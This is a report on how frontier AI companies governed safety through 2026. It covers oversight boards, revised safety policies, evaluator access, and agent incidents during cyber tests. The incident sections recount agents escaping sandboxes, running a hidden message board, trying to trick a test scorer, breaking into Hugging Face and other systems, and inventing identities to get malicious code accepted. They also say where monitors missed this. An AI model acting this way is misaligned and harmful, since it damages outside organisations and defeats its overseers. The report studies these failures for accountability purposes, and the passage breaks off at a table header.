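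The Foundation still has considerable formal power. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, oversees safety across both organisations. In an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI accepted that the committee could halt a model's release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds. This power is more practical than dismissing the chief executive, because the committee can deal with a dangerous model without starting a fight over who runs the company.

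Critics thought the plan would weaken the mission. The campaign Not For Private Gain argued in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission above investors' interests. The final terms partly addressed this by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. On other matters, they can weigh the mission against profit. But many decisions, such as how quickly to train the next model, involve both safety and profit.

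Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so if the Group's board made a reckless decision, the Foundation would rely largely on the same people to overrule it. Kolter, however, serves only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's meetings without a vote, which gives him some distance from its commercial decisions.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in the business. It received 26% of OpenAI Group's shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI says this aligns the Foundation's incentives with the company's growth. Growth gives the Foundation more to spend on charity, but a delay that lowers the share price would cost it money. The restructuring also did not remove the pressures of 2023, since OpenAI still needs its staff, investors and customers.

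In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former OpenAI employee, to its board and its safety committee. Like Kolter, he has no vote on the Group's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a meaningful risk that people would soon lose control of AI, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

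Christiano's appointment partly addresses an earlier complaint by Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024. She testified that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. Christiano can recognise a weak safety argument, but the committee must also be willing to act on what he finds. He asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", not by his decision to join.

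One such result would be a release that the committee stopped against management's wishes. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is a possible example, but the committee may only have advised the slowdown or learned of it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano had previously been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic announced in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. The trustees are people outside the company who have no financial stake in it and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets it elect one of the company's directors at first and eventually a majority.

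This design has an advantage over OpenAI's. The trustees do not sit on the company's board, so they can replace its directors without voting themselves out. They can also change the board gradually, well before a crisis. The trust chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

However, the trustees cannot block a model themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to overrule Anthropic's executives, and those directors could face the same threats from staff and investors that defeated OpenAI's board. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That protects Anthropic from incompetent trustees, but it also lets investors remove the trustees' powers when they become inconvenient.

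The trust would face a test if its trustees used their votes to stop something that Anthropic's executives and largest investors wanted. Electing Kreps and Hastings was not such a test, because Anthropic's leaders welcomed both. Anthropic has also slowed some of its work in 2026, but if its executives chose to do so, outsiders can't infer from that whether the trust could have forced them.

### Who had something the company needed?

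DeepMind's founders and Google's council had nothing that Google needed badly enough to make it give up control. OpenAI's board had legal authority, but the staff and Microsoft could threaten to rebuild the company elsewhere. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were in a stronger position in 2025 because OpenAI could not easily restructure over their objections. After talks with them, it kept the non-profit in control. Oversight bodies may therefore have more influence when a company needs their approval for something it cannot get elsewhere.

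This is a tentative conclusion from a few cases, most of which became public because something went wrong. A board's successes are as hard to see as a safety team's. For example, executives may drop a risky plan because they expect the board to object.

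## Did companies keep their written safety commitments?

When a company publishes a safety commitment, anyone can compare it with what the company does. Companies can rewrite most of their commitments, so a fair comparison must use the version that applied at the time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections Anthropic would need at each. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

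At first Anthropic said only that it might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It reasoned that this would add little to the total risk.

Anthropic also narrowed a security standard shortly before it had to meet it. The standard had required protection against theft of model weights, including by most Anthropic employees. On 14 May 2025 the company excluded theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic may have had good reason to think the old version unachievable, but it made the change just as meeting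 that version would have become burdensome.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

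Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

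Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *TIME* that he understood the change but saw it as a bad sign for society's readiness. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. This is another case of Yudkowsky's fire-alarm problem, because Anthropic had chosen a signal in advance and then gave up its promise to act on it unilaterally.

Karnofsky's defence works against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but less well against the complaint that the promise was worth less than people thought. A promise to pause is most useful when rivals are not pausing, and Anthropic dropped its promise for that situation. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's had also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

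Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the old rule with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", published Risk Reports on the company's models, and outside review of those reports. The outside review has begun. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and issued an updated review that anticipated the changes. Outsiders can now examine more of Anthropic's reasoning, but they can no longer use the old rule to tell when the company has to stop.

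Anyone checking whether Anthropic complied in a given month also has to work out which of nine versions of the policy applied. According to the changelog Anthropic published in July, the company revised the policy three times in the 29 months before version 3.0 and four times in the four and a half months after it. It posts marked-up copies of most of the recent versions, which makes the changes easy to find.

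### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model's risk in several areas as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored above medium after safeguards, and not to continue developing one that still scored above high.

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework around two levels of capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI also added that it "may adjust" its own requirements if another company releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

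OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI follows these conditions, it cannot weaken its requirements in secret. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and each company could use the same reasoning to lower its own standard a little while keeping slightly stronger safeguards than the least careful company.

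#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The framework's wording caused a dispute in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Some safety experts said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability.

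OpenAI's reply became harder to rely on after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the models in that attack reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet the condition. GPT-5.3-Codex was not one of them, so the attack does not settle whether OpenAI was right about that model, but it shows how much can depend on a company's judgement that a model lacks a certain ability.

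#### Did OpenAI stop at the Critical level?

The framework faced a harder test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that the unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pause development at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many other Astra tasks would wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems, but some training and testing that met the new requirements continued.

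OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new system, automated monitors inspect a model's internal activity and actions. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

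OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI accepted real delays, and it probably kept its promise if that only required stopping work that lacked adequate safeguards, but not fully if it required halting all development. The company judged when the model had reached the threshold, designed the safeguards and decided they were good enough, all in less than four weeks.

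#### Rewriting the rules again

In its August post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because it needed a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite had already begun. Some of the new rules are stricter. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also said it would train frontier models without live internet access.

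The company wrote only that its Safety Advisory Group and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee "may" review or oversee these decisions. If the new framework has the same wording, outsiders will not be able to treat a skipped review as a breach.

Later in 2026 OpenAI called for leading developers to agree on capability thresholds and prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wanted common rules so that careful companies would not suffer commercially. Anthropic's version 3.0 also opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Both companies now ask for collective rules on matters where they once made their own promises.

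### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report with every significant new public model, covering the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Companies usually publish this information in a "model card". On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card.

Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch in early April that the company had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it made the model generally available. Yet within days of the launch, Google had opened the model to everyone who used its free Gemini app.

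Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Critics complained that it contained little about safety test results. A fuller version followed on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

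The disagreement is partly about what "release" means. Google did not declare the model generally available until June, so the card was early if "release" means general availability. But a model card is meant to tell people about risks before or while they use a model, and the public faces the same risks from an experimental model as from a finished one. On any reading that serves this purpose, Google met its promise late. If a company can delay its duties by calling a powerful model "experimental", it can delay them for as long as it likes.

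### What do the compliance scores measure?

Single cases like this one may not be typical, so researchers have also scored companies systematically. The scores are easy to misread because a percentage may be based on a company's documents, public evidence of its actions, or both.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of each company's framework. On each of 65 criteria, a company scored 0% if its framework did not mention the practice, 25% if it addressed it partly, 50% if it addressed it moderately, and up to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Two researchers produced the initial scores, two others checked them, and the team combined them into a weighted average. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

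Anthropic's 34% rates what its policy says, not whether the company did it. A company that wrote that it "will" hire outside auditors for every model and never did would score higher than one that wrote that it "may consider" auditors and always hired them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that they did not judge whether a promised process would work. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before it dropped the pause.

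Some of the lowest scores were for roles that could challenge a decision from inside the company. The median score for appointing a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Without such a statement, it is hard to show that a company has exceeded its limit.

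The ranking also depends on what assessors count. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in the study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' other safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped it write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

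Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments came closer to grading what companies did, because it gave credit for public evidence of action. OpenAI could score 83% in that study and 33% for its framework because the White House commitments were fairly undemanding, while the framework fell well short of the standards that Stelling and colleagues applied.

#### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues found twelve frameworks and named six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Their list leaves out IBM and Samsung, which also signed. That probably explains why another count reached eight.

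Some signatories may no longer have had much reason to publish. Inflection, for example, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 and stopped competing at the frontier. That excuse does not apply to Mistral or Zhipu, which kept releasing advanced models.

Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety framework, but its case shows that having one may prove little. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, contained no such thresholds. xAI had also promised to share evaluation results, but it launched Grok 4 without a model card and published one about six weeks later.

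### Letting outside evaluators in

Most of these assessments rely on what companies choose to publish. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

Normally, outside evaluators get a model for a short time and see little of how the company trained it. Even in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent only six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators who stay for months could read more of the records themselves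 and ask staff about what they find.

#### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. The choice was awkward because Anthropic was paying for the work and the two companies already ran a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, cites an open letter from a group of evaluators who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

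Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks, company equipment and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It withholds customer data, legal advice and, in most cases, the design of its models.

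#### What OpenAI has delivered

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

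The terms differ considerably from Anthropic's agreement with METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | An approved team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Much the same as in-house risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
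| Conversations with staff | Encouraged | Approved staff, with others on request | Approved researchers |
| Publication | No company veto, with redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

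Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that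 assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought it might meet OpenAI's weaker commitment under the White House accord on AI that companies signed later in September. OpenAI described the programme as support for that commitment, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reported. If OpenAI now measures itself against the accord, it has replaced Altman's pledge with a weaker one without saying so.

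Still, the programme could give OpenAI's overseers information that the directors of 2023 lacked. Transluce will send its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. It can also raise disputes about its access directly with the committee. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) allows Apollo to explain publicly the limits on its work. OpenAI can keep some evidence private, but these terms would make that hard to hide.

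Nobody yet knows whether embedded evaluators change a company's decisions. Transluce's pilot runs into January 2027, and the organisation hopes to follow it with a broader assessment. Before OpenAI's programme began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the idea "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence. A good test would be how a developer responds to a report that criticises a model it wants to release soon.

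### Kept, late, rewritten or broken?

The table sorts the main promises by what the companies had done by December 2026.

| Promise | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside review of its Risk Reports | Kept so far | METR reviewed a section of the February 2026 report |
| Anthropic: employee-like access for evaluators | Kept, with some exclusions | METR's team started within five weeks |
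| OpenAI: pause at the Critical level | Partly kept | It paused much of the work, but some Astra training continued |
| Google: a report with each significant model | Kept late | The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card came after 22 days |
| xAI: share evaluation results | Kept late | The Grok 4 card came about six weeks after launch |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Rewritten before it bound | Version 3.0 removed the unilateral promise |
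| Anthropic: protect weights from most insiders | Rewritten before it bound | It narrowed the standard eight days before using it |
| Six or more Seoul signatories: publish a framework | Broken | They had published nothing well after the deadline |
| OpenAI: employee-like access for evaluators | Not kept so far | Its assessors have much narrower access |

Anthropic's promise to pause is the hardest to classify. Calling it "rewritten before it bound" assumes that Anthropic could still have met its old requirements in February 2026. If its leaders already knew that they could not adequately protect the next model, the old policy would soon have forced them to stop, and removing the promise would look much more like breaking it. Anthropic has the evidence to show which was true.

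The outright breaches in the table involve simple promises, such as publishing a document by a given date. This does not show that companies are more careful about difficult promises, because outsiders can easily see that a document is missing but may not know that a model has reached a dangerous threshold. The company can also revise the threshold before anyone else finds out that the model reached it.

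## How were early warnings handled before the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Outsiders can compare a company's published promises with its actions, but they rarely see the warnings its staff received. The incidents of 2026 are an exception. After AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts that included some of their own mistakes. These accounts show roughly who knew about each warning, who could have stopped the work, and how long each step took.

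### OpenAI's three warnings

OpenAI ran its tests in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that a model is not supposed to be able to leave. The agents needed software packages for their work, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that supplied these. Agents in training runs used the service in two ways that OpenAI had not intended. According to OpenAI's technical report, they began using it to leave notes for one another on 12 May 2026, and by 26 May some had also used it to reach the internet.

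An OpenAI team noticed both problems at about that time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not disclose whether the team reported them, or to whom.

The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI has not explained why, but models are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, so the activity may have looked like the test working as intended.

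By then agents had gained administrator access to the package service, and they kept it for nine days. Late on 4 July they overloaded the service and it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day and discovered how much control the agents had. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the route they had found and told the service's maker about the flaw. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect.

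According to OpenAI, the leaders who decided what to fix in the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. But one team had seen agents using it in May, and the on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier.

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Its repairs had dealt with one flaw but not with why the agents were looking for flaws. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The model most responsible for the attack had also been in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more during part of its training, and had sometimes been rewarded for it.

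In MIRI's terms, the responders showed ordinary paranoia but not security mindset. They blocked the attack they had found, but the test's safety still depended on the agents being unable to find another. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

### The attack and its discovery

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account of what happened next. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on tasks they could not solve.

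Some of the clearest warnings were in the agents' own chains of thought. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another called it "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

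OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, staff received one, correctly identified its source and let the test continue.

Hugging Face also missed a chance to respond sooner. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the year's incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, reports that the company's security systems detected signs of an attack but did not rate them as serious enough to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

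OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered its role because agents had separately begun attacking its systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's package service, so it might eventually have identified the source on its own.

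OpenAI disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. In August, OpenAI described the pre-release model as an internal prototype it had not intended to release.

Staff needed several days to stop the models after deciding to do so. OpenAI had shut down all known work involving the second model's family by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. It has since begun building tools that can halt a whole type of test at once. It also promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The promise suggests that staff had been unsure who could make these decisions.

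#### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August. It wrote in the report that early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, but in the summary that they "should" have. It also admitted in the summary that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings had contributed to the incident. Axios wrote that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

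OpenAI missed the warnings in the agents' reasoning because nothing was monitoring it, and better monitoring could fix that. But people saw the warnings in May and June, and OpenAI failed to act on them. It also needed a reliable way to get those people's observations to someone with the authority and willingness to stop the work.

No outsider has checked OpenAI's account of who knew what. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's response. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It acknowledged that some of its drafting and redaction decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI provided more data when METR pointed out gaps. But METR's report can't establish why staff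 did not escalate the warning in May.

### What Anthropic's checks missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

| Incident (2026) | Break-in | Developer discovered it | Affected organisations notified | Public disclosure |
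|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, although it had found only that Claude might have reached the internet. OpenAI's staff had more evidence on 27 June but let their test continue. However, Anthropic had the advantage of having just seen what happened at OpenAI.

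The longer delay came before the review, while nobody was checking. The tests ran in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither noticed. Of the three organisations in the first group, the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins either.

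These failures happened even though Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy in April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The company had monitored some risky evaluations as they happened, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had also relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly, with little else to stop a model if the setup was wrong.

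Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set in which the model had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR to review, before METR had started work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no other incidents as serious.

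Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. It had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real. More monitoring would have helped, but one of Anthropic's newer monitors would still have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The monitor classed the environment as simulated because of the model's written reasoning. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

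The same reasoning had influenced Anthropic's first public explanation. In July the company said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had described the internet as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been biased towards believing this and had been willing to cause harm to complete their task. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Disclosing the incidents quickly let the affected organisations begin repairs, but it also meant the public first heard an explanation that Anthropic later withdrew.

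Anthropic did act on some earlier warnings. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the active ones for repair. But in some cases human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

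### Tests with internet access left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July it ran 122 cyber tests with the developers' usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

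AISI began these runs four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, so it had reason to expect that agents might attack outside systems. Running the tests was not necessarily a mistake, since an institute that studies dangerous behaviour may need realistic conditions. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the open internet or deceiving people. Any harm was prevented by a maintainer who refused the code and a member of the public who isolated it, neither of whom had agreed to take part in a safety test.

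AISI's results became public on 4 August, a week after the runs ended. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs, and none of the other results here include a rate. The figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had removed safeguards that customers' versions of the models have.

Some warnings were in public records before any company disclosed them. Transluce, one of the groups that later assessed OpenAI, searched the logs of a website-scanning service. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, it found that agents had tried three times between 25 May and 21 June to probe organisations that publish data, after failing to get the data normally. One target was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the probes succeeded, but in the Australian case the agent then retrieved the public file it needed from another of the institute's servers. Transluce linked two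 of the three cases to OpenAI's agents and found similar behaviour as early as 6 March.

OpenAI has since said that it is notifying dozens of outside organisations and that reviewing its logs "will take months to complete". Some organisations may therefore not learn until long afterwards that an agent probed their systems. Until then, they cannot easily check for damage, and a developer could repeat a mistake it has not yet found in its own logs.

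### Did organisations get used to the danger?

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 18 incidents with 11 groups of theories from criminology and safety research to see which groups fitted best. Each researcher classified the incidents separately, and then they resolved their disagreements. Theories about organisations that overlook warnings were among the three groups that fitted best.

Two parts of the record support those theories. First, OpenAI's staff did not escalate the warnings of late May, and the company resumed testing after an incomplete repair. Second, all three organisations tested models without the safeguards in customers' versions, although AISI did so deliberately. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend giving staff the authority to stop work, setting rules for escalating weak signals, and protecting tests as well as products.

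One qualification to the case for equal protection is that developers switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do without them. OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test, but they might also hide some of the abilities it wanted to measure. A monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff would be much less likely to distort the results, so OpenAI had a weaker excuse for leaving out monitoring than for leaving out the other safeguards.

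Lemieux and Abouzeid don't claim to have shown that missed escalation caused the attack. They studied incidents that had happened and been disclosed, so they had no comparable cases in which staff raised the alarm and prevented harm. Hindsight is also a problem, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff had checked before 27 June and found to be harmless. The possibility of frequent false alarms is a reasonable defence of the on-call staff, but a weak one for restarting the tests in July, when responders already knew that agents had taken control of an internal service.

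A stronger accusation would be that OpenAI had come to accept dangerous behaviour as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to see breaches of a safety rule as normal because no disaster has followed. Lemieux and Abouzeid say the accusation remains a hypothesis, because one episode per organisation cannot show repeated acceptance.

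To demonstrate normalisation, investigators would have to show that staff recognised a breach, accepted it, saw no harm follow, and as a result accepted later or worse breaches more readily. A single bad decision would not be enough, because it could result from missing information, poor judgement or confusion about who was in charge.

The evidence does not show that OpenAI's decision about one warning influenced its decision about the next, though the three warnings may look like such a series. The leaders in July did not know about the message board that others had already seen. They also treated the agents' control of the package service as a security incident and tried to fix it. So far, the record looks more like a failure to share information than like people growing used to a danger they all understood.

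OpenAI and Anthropic have records that could help settle whether their staff grew used to warnings and began to discount them. OpenAI could examine how its staff handled alerts from earlier hacking tests, and whether they required stronger evidence to stop a test as more alerts ended without harm. Anthropic could do the same for the warnings about training environments that its reviewers dismissed. If reviewers dismissed more warnings of the same seriousness over time and cited earlier false alarms as the reason, that would be much better evidence of normalisation than anything either company has published.

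## When has a safety effort held under pressure?

Frontier AI companies stopped or delayed valuable work several times in 2026 because of safety concerns. These cases are evidence against the claim that safety efforts always fail.

| What the company held back | Trigger | How long | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
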